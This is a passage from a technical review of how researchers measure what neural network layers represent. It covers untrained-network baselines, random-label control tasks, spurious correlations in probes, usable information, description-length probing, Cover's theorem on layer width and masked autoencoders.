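Random filters came within two points of trained ones, but only when combined with the right operations, including rectification, which here means taking the absolute value. Without it, positive and negative responses at neighbouring positions can cancel when the network averages them.

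Jarrett and colleagues also searched for the input that most strongly activated each random unit after pooling. They found faint stripes at a particular orientation, much like the inputs that most strongly activate trained units. The general reason, according to *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, is that some combinations of convolution and pooling respond selectively to certain spatial frequencies and tolerate shifts in position, whatever their weights.

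### Why the results with random weights disagree

Yosinski and colleagues got a very different result on ImageNet. They froze the first *n* layers of their eight-layer network at random weights and trained the layers above. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more.

This doesn't show that three random layers destroy the information in a photograph, because the training loss failed to converge with those layers, and Yosinski and colleagues note that other settings might work much better. Their supplementary tests also give reason to suspect the training procedure, since networks in which every layer could learn also ended at chance when they had between 5 and 100 photographs per class. Architecture matters too. In the experiment by Zhang, Bengio and Singer described earlier, a ResNet with most of its blocks frozen at random weights did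 nearly as well on CIFAR-10 as a fully trained one, perhaps because its shortcuts carry the input past the random blocks.

The amount of training data also helps explain the disagreement. Jarrett and colleagues' trained filters had learned from only about 3,000 Caltech-101 photographs, the same ones used to train the classifier. On NORB, which has up to 4,860 training images per class, random filters performed about as well as trained ones only when training images were scarce. Donahue and colleagues reached 84.8% on Caltech-101 with a frozen layer that had learned from ImageNet. Random filters therefore nearly matched filters trained on very little data, which is a much weaker result than matching a pretrained network.

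In language, scarce data had the opposite effect. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained networks almost matched trained ones at part-of-speech tagging. When Zhang and Bowman gave the readout fewer examples, the trained networks did clearly better. Those networks had already learned from other text, so the reduction affected only the readout. Comparing networks with a small training set for the readout can therefore show a benefit of training that is hard to see with a large one.

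Some studies compare random features with raw pixels instead of trained features, which makes the random features look better. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear classifier to 4,096 random features and reached 10.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 3.4% from about 150,000 pixel values. With 31,568 random features, accuracy rose to 12.2%. The trained ResNet-50s of Kornblith and colleagues reached about 77%.

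Each of these random features was the single output of a separate, randomly initialised ResNet-18. The result shows what this architecture tends to compute before training, averaged over many random initialisations. It does not give a baseline for any particular hidden layer. That would require reading the same layer in an untrained copy of the network.

### What training strengthens and suppresses

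The obvious way to use an untrained baseline is to subtract it:

gain from training at layer *k* = Sₖ(T) in the trained network − Sₖ(T) in the untrained network

The trained and untrained networks have the same architecture, so subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's also accounts for the layer's width. However, the result is a net change, and training can make some properties easier to read and others harder.

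In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured these changes with artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to name one of the three properties, then fitted linear readouts to the upper layers to predict each of the three.

Colour, shape and texture were all readable above chance before training. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture, and was perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter formed the outline of a larger letter. Readouts of the same untrained layer classified both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy, against a chance level of 4.3%.

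Training raised the score for the property the network had to name, unless that score was already perfect. It lowered the scores for the other properties, though they stayed above chance. A network trained on shape therefore had less readable colour information than before training. Someone who compared its colour score only with chance might wrongly conclude that learning shapes had also taught it about colour.

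Training did not always preserve properties that were useful for the task. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the trained AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the trained network represented shape better than texture. In both cases, the property that was easier to read from the untrained network was also easier to read after training. This suggests that an untrained baseline can also help to predict which of several useful properties a network will learn.

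### Copying one trained property onto random weights

An untrained layer differs from a trained one in many ways at once. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these differences. They did not measure transfer to a new task. Instead they asked how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the patch of input that a convolutional layer had received, using only the layer's output for that patch:

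R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Each trained layer was compared with a random layer of the same shape that received the same input from the trained network. This isolates the effect of that layer's weights, whereas using a fully untrained network would also change all the layers below it.

In 10 of 13 trained networks, the trained layers preserved less of their input on average than the random layers did. To find out why, the researchers started from random weights and copied one property of the trained weights at a time. These properties included the singular vectors, which are the input directions the layer responds to and the output directions those produce, and the singular values, which set how strongly each input direction affects the output. The researchers also copied how often each channel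 was active.

Copying the singular vectors improved reconstruction in 11 of the 13 networks, but copying the singular values or the activity rates made it worse in all 13. In ResNet-50, the singular vectors raised R² by 0.035, the singular values lowered it by 0.021, and the activity rates lowered it by 0.022. The overall difference between trained and random layers was −0.003, which the choice of decoder could explain. A trained layer can thus match its untrained baseline even though training has changed it considerably. No single property accounted for the difference in every network, and the copied properties may interact.

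A layer that discards irrelevant detail may be better for classification than one that preserves more of the input, so these results don't predict transfer scores. But the same kind of cancellation could occur in those scores, so a gain of zero is weak evidence that training left a layer unchanged.

### Random labels and selectivity

Comparison with an untrained network doesn't show how much of the task the readout learned by itself. This is a particular problem in language, where a readout can do well at part-of-speech tagging by identifying each word and memorising its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this kind of memorisation.

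For part-of-speech tagging, they constructed the control task as follows.

1. List every distinct word in the vocabulary.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Fit the same kind of readout to the same representations with these new labels, and test it on held-out sentences.

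The word "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run", but if the random draw assigns it the tag "adverb", it has that tag in both. The random tags follow no grammatical pattern, so the readout can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. In held-out sentences, it can correctly tag words that appeared in training, but it can only guess at new ones.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

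selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The following invented numbers are for two readouts of the same layer, tested on 1,000 words.

| Readout | Correct real tags | Correct random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 950 | 600 | 35 points |
| Large | 960 | 920 | 4 points |

The large readout scores one point higher on the real task, but it can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 96% is weaker evidence that the layer represents parts of speech.

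Hewitt and Liang's own results were similar. They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model whose two recurrent layers process a sentence word by word in both directions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Readout | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
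| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger readouts gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Even the linear readout memorised a great deal. Shrinking the readout's hidden layer to 10 units made it much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such readouts, did not help those with hidden layers.

The larger readout often mislabelled the word "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, while the linear readout more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger readout detected signs of a plural and of a name separately, and combined them itself.

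Low selectivity doesn't prove that a readout's extra accuracy is spurious. In the control task for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, each word had a fixed target, which was itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence. The simplest readout scored 89.0% on the real task with a selectivity of 6.6, while a readout with one hidden layer scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. After Hewitt and Liang adjusted the simplest readout and larger ones to be selective, the larger ones could still be more accurate. They concluded that some information about sentence structure was present in a form that the simplest readout could not use.

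### Selectivity and the comparison of layers

Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained recurrent network running on ELMo's trained word vectors. The table shows the results for linear readouts.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
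| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has the highest accuracy, and layer 2 is barely more accurate than the untrained network, but layer 2 has the highest selectivity by a clear margin. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to individual words being easier to identify in layer 1 and in the untrained network, which lets readouts there rely on remembering each word's tag. A readout of layer 2 has to get more of its accuracy from something else, presumably the grammatical information that the layer adds.

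But layer 2's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower score on random tags, since its score on the real tags is 0.6 points below layer 1's. A layer that lost information about word identity and gained nothing would also become more selective if its score on the real tags stayed about the same. It is therefore best to report selectivity together with the scores on real and random tags. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

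### Whether random labels isolate the readout

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the readout can learn. If so, the score on random labels should be about the same whatever representation the readout receives. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by comparing GPT-2, a transformer trained to predict the next word, with a copy with random weights.

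They used a linear readout of the last layer, a larger readout of all the layers combined, and their own method, probing via prompting. The third method learns a series of vectors to place before the text, and the frozen model then predicts the tag as its next token, without a separate classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
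|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |
| Larger readout | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |

Every method did worse on random tags when GPT-2's weights were random than when they were trained, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the readout. Trained representations apparently make words easier to identify or to associate with arbitrary labels.

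The two controls also give conflicting evidence about how much prompting learns by itself. On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity (19.80 points, against 40.81 for the linear readout), which suggests that it learns the most. But it fails almost completely on the random model, which suggests that it learns the least. Always choosing the most common tag would score 12.58% there.

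This is a good objection to treating the control score as a measure of the readout alone. It is a weaker objection to Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which already assumes that some representations make memorisation easier than others. The random model doesn't isolate the readout either. Li and colleagues suggest that its noise may interfere with learning the prompt, so prompting could fail there even if it could learn a good deal by itself. Researchers still disagree about how powerful a readout should be, and neither control settles the question.

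### A readout for one property can detect another

Random labels can't show that a readout has found a real pattern in the layer that belongs to a different property from the one being tested. Suppose a test set has 100 kitchens and 100 other rooms, with stoves in 90 of the kitchens and 10 of the other rooms. If the layer represents only whether a room has a stove, a readout could still score 90% at recognising kitchens. An untrained network might score much lower, and random labels would be hard to learn, so the result would pass both earlier controls.

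Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, produced this situation deliberately. They trained a network to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "no" and "never". Negation therefore could not help with the task. They then fitted a readout to detect negation words from the network's representation, using datasets in which negation and contradiction went together to different degrees:

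κ = the share of examples in which the two labels match

With κ at 0.5, the labels were unrelated and the readout scored about 50%, as expected if the representation contained no usable information about negation. As κ rose, the readout's accuracy rose too. A readout that detected only contradiction would be right in a fraction κ of cases, so with κ at 0.8 it could reach 80% without detecting negation. The researchers found the same pattern with artificial sentences, where the main task was to detect number words and the readout had to detect sentence length.

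Kumar and colleagues prove that this problem can persist even when the layer represents the right property and that property alone is enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns readouts that maximize the margin between classes, like the support vector machines described earlier. An invented layer with two numbers illustrates the idea. The first is 1 if there is a stove and −1 if not, and the second is 1 for a kitchen and −1 for another room.

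If the training photographs are all (1, 1) or (−1, −1), a readout that uses only the second number puts each photograph at a distance of 1 from the boundary. One that uses both numbers equally puts each at a distance of √2, about 1.41, so the fitting procedure selects it. For a kitchen without a stove, (−1, 1), the two numbers cancel and this readout favors neither label, although the layer represents the room perfectly.

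### Balanced data and held-out conditions

The simplest remedy is to balance the test set. With 50 photographs each of kitchens with stoves, kitchens without stoves, other rooms with stoves and other rooms without, the readout that detects only stoves scores 50%. Kumar and colleagues recommend looking separately at the examples that break the correlation, here the kitchens without stoves and the other rooms with them. They compare a readout's accuracy on this minority with that of a clean readout, fitted to data in which the correlated property never varies:

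spuriousness = |1 − (minority accuracy of the readout / minority accuracy of the clean readout)|

If the two accuracies are 45% and 90%, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the readout is as accurate on the minority as the clean readout.

A balanced test set shows whether a readout depends on the correlation, but a poor result doesn't show that the layer lacks the right information. In the two-number example, the layer had that information, but the readout used the wrong number. If the readout's training data is balanced too, fitting then favors the right number. On Uselis and Oh's bird photographs, changing the data used to fit a readout raised its score considerably.

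Another remedy is to hold out some conditions completely. For example, Hermann and Lampinen could test their colour-naming networks on squares, triangles and circles after training them only on other shapes. A network that had memorised particular combinations of shape and colour would fail on the new shapes. The same split works for a readout. In part-of-speech tagging, testing the readout on words absent from its training data would prevent it from relying on remembered tags.

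Both remedies require the experimenter to know which properties are correlated and to have labels for them. This is easy with artificial images, but ordinary photographs and text contain many correlations that nobody has labelled. A result on balanced data therefore rules out only the alternatives that someone thought to test.

### Controls for a claim about a layer

A claim that training made a layer represent some property needs the following checks:

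- Score the same readout on the raw input and on the same layer of several untrained copies of the network.
- Fit the readout to random labels at every layer under comparison, and report the real and random scores as well as their difference.
- Balance the known correlated properties in both the training and test data for the readout, or test it on values of those properties that it has not seen.
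- When a score is close to chance, check that training converged before concluding that the information is missing.

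## Theory of what a transfer score measures

Controls help to show whether a score reflects what a layer learned, but they don't establish what the score measures. Alain and Bengio came to linear readouts by considering an apparent contradiction. The data processing inequality implies that a layer can have no more information about an image's label than the layer before it, yet in ResNet-50 the readouts' error fell from 0.99 to 0.31 with depth. These facts are consistent because the inequality concerns what an observer with unlimited computing power could extract, while the error depends on what a linear readout can extract.

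### Exclusive-or before and after one layer

A small example shows both facts. Two input bits, x₁ and x₂, take each of their four combinations equally often, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise. Together the bits determine the label, so they have one bit of mutual information with it, the most possible for a yes-or-no label.

A linear readout predicts 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. Labeling (0, 0) and (1, 1) correctly requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Labeling (1, 0) and (0, 1) correctly requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no choice of weights and bias labels all four points correctly.

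An added layer can pass on the two bits and their product, which a single rectified unit can compute as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | Product | x₁ + x₂ − 2 · product | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs and equals the label in every row, so a linear readout now succeeds. The layer has added no information, since the two bits determine the product.

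Exclusive-or is the simplest function that a linear unit cannot compute. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) gives a four-variable example, x₀x₁ + x₂x₃, and notes that the share of yes-or-no functions a linear unit can compute falls sharply as the number of variables grows.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this difference into a measurable quantity. They first fix a family V of allowed readouts, such as all linear classifiers. Each readout f gives a probability to every possible label. The loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a readout that gives 50% to the correct label loses 1 bit. The lowest average loss that any readout in the family can approach is

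H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](Y)

where R is the representation and Y the label. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for readouts that receive no representation and can only learn how common each label is. Usable information is the reduction in loss that the representation allows:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R)

For exclusive-or, let V be the linear classifiers that turn a weighted sum into a probability with the logistic function. Without the input bits, the best prediction is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of 1 bit, and adding the input bits doesn't improve on this. If the classifier also receives the product of the input bits, large enough weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0.

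| Readout receives | Loss without the representation | Loss with it | Usable information | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two bits and their product | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The layer has therefore created one bit of usable information while leaving the mutual information unchanged.

Accuracy can be above chance even when usable information is zero, as it is here. A linear readout of the two bits reaches its best accuracy, 75%, by predicting 1 whenever either bit is 1. But it must then give 1 a higher probability for (1, 1), where the answer is 0, than for (1, 0) or (0, 1), and that one error adds more to the loss than the three correct answers remove. Most transfer scores are accuracies, so they only approximate usable information.

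If V contains every possible readout, usable information equals mutual information. If V is restricted, usable information can violate the data processing inequality, meaning that processing the input can increase it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted text. When the public key is known, unlimited computation could recover the original message, so the encrypted and original texts have the same mutual information with any label. A program that classifies ordinary language can use only the original text, so decryption increases usable information.

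The reconstruction scores of Spiridonov and colleagues show that usable information decreases with depth. Excluding layers whose filters cover a single position, their linear decoders recovered almost all the variation in the first layer's input but only 10% to 40% in the last layer's in seven of nine ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50. So deeper in ResNet-50, object names became easier to read, while the details of each layer's input generally became harder to reconstruct. The degree to which a layer compressed its input predicted the loss more consistently than its depth did.

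Usable information also comes with a guarantee about estimates from limited data. If N is the number of examples and no log-probability lies outside the range −B to B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error of the estimate is at most

4 · C_N + 2B · √(2 · log(1/δ) / N)

where C_N measures how well the family can fit random noise in N examples. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes about four times as many examples. A more powerful family has a larger C_N and needs more data for an equally reliable estimate. Mutual information allows unlimited readouts and is notoriously hard to estimate for representations with many numbers.

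### The dispute over readout power

The definition makes every score relative to a family of readouts but leaves the choice of family open. Alain and Bengio chose linear readouts because the network's own last layer is a linear classifier, so the purpose of the earlier layers is to produce features it can use. A linear readout at layer 5 measures how far the network has progressed toward such features by that layer. Its simplicity also limits how much of the task it can learn itself.

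This argument is weaker for targets other than the source labels, because training doesn't require the network to make them linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which networks use other formats, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and word positions arranged in concentric shells. A linear classifier can still pick out one day by cutting off one point of the circle, but it can't separate an inner shell from the one around it.

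The survey also describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues with a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones. When the labels were instead "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth layer. A piece's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the current player and which colour that player has. A low linear score can therefore mean that the experimenter chose the wrong labels for information the layer represents clearly.

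In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for using the most powerful readout available to estimate how much information a representation R has about a label T. This quantity is the mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A readout's average loss equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative penalty for the readout's own errors. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better readout gives a closer bound. On this view, it is a mistake to worry that a readout has "just learned the task", because it can predict the labels only from information in the representation. They also object to preferring selective readouts, because this penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a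 language.

They say themselves that their argument implies a perfect readout would tell us about the language and nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The data processing inequality then applies in both directions, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

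Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues illustrate how far real readouts are from perfect ones. In 11 languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They trained 50 readouts for each estimate and kept the best. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's, since they also determine which word it is. But the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data, and conclude that the field should define "ease of extraction" more precisely.

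*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that comparing BERT with a simplified version of its own vectors is equivalent to the random-label approach, provided the control is randomised.

A powerful readout is the right choice for testing whether information is absent from a layer. If a linear readout fails, the information may still be there in another format, so failure by a strong, well-trained readout is better evidence that it's gone. That power is a drawback when comparing layers, because a perfect readout gives the same score to every layer that still determines the input.

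### Counting the effort of extraction

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is to extract the labels from the representations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A readout that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but Bob doesn't have Alice's trained readout, so the bits needed to convey it count too.

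One solution, the online code, sends the labels in portions. Alice sends the first portion without any prediction. She and Bob then each train the same readout on the labels sent so far, which Alice uses to encode the next portion and Bob uses to decode it. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The following invented example has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and its numbers are in bits.

| | First 100 labels | Next 300 | Last 600 | Total |
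|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 100 | 150 | 120 | 370 |
| Layer B | 100 | 270 | 300 | 670 |

A readout trained on all 1,000 labels might be equally accurate for both layers. The online code would still be shorter for layer A, because layer A's readout needs fewer examples to learn the task. The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send the readout's weights. It uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise, and removes units that the readout doesn't need.

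Voita and Titov applied both methods to ELMo. They used Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech labels and random tags, and a readout with two hidden layers. Each cell in the table gives the result for the part-of-speech labels, then for the random tags. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before any context is added.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (thousands of bits) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
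|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the readout was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. The variational method kept 214 and 137 units in the readout's hidden layers for the random tags, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy changed with the random seed, while their description lengths were clearly different.

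These results help answer the question that selectivity left open. Encoding the real tags took fewer bits with layer 1's representations than with layer 2's, so the tags were easier to extract from layer 1, even though layer 2 had higher selectivity.

Description length is less decisive when layers have similar scores. Voita and Titov also tested seven of the language tasks used by Tenney and colleagues. For entities and for relations between nouns, the variational code was shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2, while the online code was shorter at layer 2. For coreference at layer 2, the variational code was longer for the trained network (56.8 thousand bits) than for one with random weights (54.3 thousand), while the online code was shorter for the trained network. Description length also depends on the kind of readout and, for the variational code, on assumptions about the readout's weights.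 However, Belinkov mentions a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which a property's description length was related to whether a model's predictions were consistent with that property, so how easily a property can be extracted may be evidence of whether the model uses it.

### Matching the readout to the next component

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a readout should instead have the same architecture as the component that receives the representation, because that component's architecture limits what the network could extract. This rule gives Alain and Bengio's linear readout only for the last hidden layer, whose output goes to a linear classifier.

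In a transformer, only attention heads combine information from several words. Each head uses two learned linear maps to score every pair of words, then turns the scores into weights. One readout has this same form, with the maps retrained, and uses the weights to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. The probability of a whole sentence's tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

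An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The readout extracted up to 28.0 bits (90%) from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa, with the best results in middle layers. It extracted far less from an untrained network. Forcing the readout's two maps to be the same, as in some earlier readouts, reduced the best English result to 23 bits. The 31.2-bit estimate also comes from a trained network, and if it is too low, the 90% figure for BERT is too high.

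This design reveals more about a layer's possible role than a readout chosen for convenience, but it shows only what the model could extract, which is an upper limit on what it does extract. When the researchers used BERT's own attention weights instead of retrained ones, no single head produced anything close to the grammatical trees. The information may be spread over several heads, or the heads may not use it.

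The choice of readout matters less when different readouts rank the layers in the same order. Belinkov cites studies in which more complex readouts scored higher but gave similar relative trends, although the trends can reverse when measured by selectivity. He also describes a proposal to report accuracy for a range of readouts from simple to complex. This is more informative for comparing layers than using a single readout, because it shows whether a layer's advantage disappears when the readout is more complex.

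### Cover's theorem and layer width

Even if every layer gets a linear readout, those readouts aren't equally powerful, because a wider layer gives its readout more numbers to weight. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how much this helps. Take *p* points, each a list of *N* numbers, and label every point yes or no. There are 2ᵖ ways to do this. Cover's theorem gives the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce without error:

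C(p, N) = 2 · Σ (p − 1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to N − 1

The points must be in general position, meaning that every set of *N* or fewer points is linearly independent (Orhan, 2014, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*). The proof adds one point at a time. Each labelling that was already possible allows at least one label for the new point, and it allows both if a boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new point. The number of labellings that allow both is the count for one dimension fewer, C(p, N − 1), so C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

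With 8 points, there are 256 labellings.

| Numbers per point | Labellings a linear boundary can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 58 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 240 | 94% |
| 8 | 256 | all |

In 8 dimensions, a linear readout can fit any two-class labels, including random ones, on up to 8 points in general position. With more points, it can fit only a share of the possible labelings. That share is one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that the change from nearly all to nearly none becomes abrupt as the number of dimensions grows. A readout that also learns a constant offset has the equivalent of one more dimension.

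Suppose 1,000 images have random yes-or-no labels, and their representations in ResNet-50 are in general position. A linear readout of an early block with 256 channels would almost certainly fail to fit the labels, while a readout of a late block with 2,048 channels could fit them perfectly. Perfect training accuracy would therefore be evidence about the early block but not about the late one. Donahue and colleagues' layer 5 had the same problem on Caltech-101, because it produced about three times as many numbers per image as there were training images.

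The theorem counts the possible labellings of the fitted points and doesn't predict accuracy on new ones. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* calls a linear unit in 10,000 dimensions "a nearly universal classifier" because it can fit about 20,000 points, but fitting them doesn't show that the unit has found a rule that works on other data. Extra width can raise a held-out score by making useful distinctions linear, or lower it by letting the readout overfit. When the target dataset is small, either effect may explain a difference in scores between layers of unequal width.

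Width also overstates a readout's power when the points aren't in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are possible in that case. If 8 representations have 8 numbers each but all lie in one plane through the origin, a linear boundary can produce at most 16 labellings, as if each had only two numbers. Widening a layer with weighted sums of its existing units therefore adds no new labellings, but a nonlinear expansion can add them.

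Each real object also produces a cloud of representations, rather than a single point, as its position, size and lighting change. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) extends the count to such clouds. If each of P objects varies without limit in D directions, the number of separable labellings is the same as for P points in N − PD dimensions. For 8 objects that each vary in 2 directions, a layer of width 20 leaves 20 − 16 = 4 dimensions, so a linear boundary can produce half of all labellings. If the variation is limited, it can produce more. In wide layers, the largest number of separable objects grows in proportion to the width, so a fair comparison of layers should use the number of separable objects per unit of width.

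Researchers can also reduce every layer's output to about the same size, as Zhang and colleagues did with AlexNet. Training a classifier on random labels at each layer directly tests how much the layer's width alone lets the classifier fit.

### Masked autoencoders and the limits of linear readouts

The opposite error is to underrate a layer because its information isn't linearly decodable. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a 24-block vision transformer to reconstruct photographs from a quarter of their patches. An encoder processed the visible patches, and a smaller decoder predicted the missing pixels. They then discarded the decoder and tested the encoder on naming ImageNet objects, a task its training had not included.

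| Trained on the object labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear readout only | 73.5 |
| Readout and the feedforward half of the last block | 79.1 |
| Readout and the whole last block | 81.0 |
| Whole network | 84.9 |

The same architecture trained on the labels from scratch reached 82.5%. The linear score alone greatly understates how useful the masked autoencoder is.

Fine-tuning the whole network changes what it represents, so the 84.9% doesn't describe the frozen layers. Tuning only the last block is more informative, because the 23 blocks below it stay frozen and the last block acts as a nonlinear readout of their output. That readout was trained on more than a million labelled photographs, so it could account for much of the score. But He and colleagues tested MoCo v3, a contrastive model, in the same way. MoCo v3 had the higher linear score, yet the masked autoencoder did better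 whenever at least one block was tuned, and led by 2.6 points with four blocks tuned. Readout power alone can't explain the reversal. The masked autoencoder's frozen blocks must have held more information about the objects in a form that a transformer block could use, or provided a better starting point for learning to use it.

Increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised the linear score from 65.5% to 73.5% but barely changed the fully fine-tuned score, which went from 84.8% to 84.9%. According to He and colleagues, the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels, and a deep decoder takes over that job, leaving the encoder's output more abstract. This resembles the effect of the discarded head in Bordes and colleagues' experiments. The linear score changed by 8 points largely because the split between encoder and decoder fell at a different stage of the reconstruction.

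A more powerful readout isn't always better in practice. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) describes tuning the last block of masked autoencoders with few labels. The largest model overfitted so badly that its accuracy was no better than chance, and the researchers had to use a linear readout instead.

Training with masked images also doesn't always produce low linear scores. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists ImageNet scores of 68.0% for the masked autoencoder, 76.7% for MoCo v3 and 78.2% for DINO, the last two of which learn by comparing views of an image. Later masked methods reached about 80%, including BEiT v2 with 80.1%. Several of them build on CLIP, whose representations already reflect image captions, and their training differs from the masked autoencoder's in other ways too. But masking evidently doesn't prevent a network from making object categories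 linearly decodable.

### When classifier features transfer in a two-layer network

Usable information describes what a score measures, but doesn't predict which new tasks a trained layer will support. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives such predictions for a very simple network. It has one hidden layer, whose output is the representation, and a second layer that classifies. The network is trained with a single gradient step on a squared-error loss. The number of examples, the input dimension and the width of the hidden layer all grow in fixed proportion. The training data may come from any distributions without heavy tails, including ones not centred on zero, which matters because different classes have different averages.

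Yoo and colleagues prove that after this step the representation consists mainly of two parts. One comes from the random starting weights, and the other depends on a new input only through its alignment with a few learned directions, one for each pair of training classes. With two equally common classes, the single direction β is half the difference between the class averages. A network trained on cats and lorries would learn a direction that runs roughly from one to the other.

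They then ask what happens to new classes. Cohesion is the expected similarity, measured by an inner product, between the representations of two examples from the same new class. Separability is minus the expected similarity between examples from two different new classes. If the new classes have averages μ₁ and μ₂, the first term of the learned part gives

separability ∝ −(β · μ₁)(β · μ₂)

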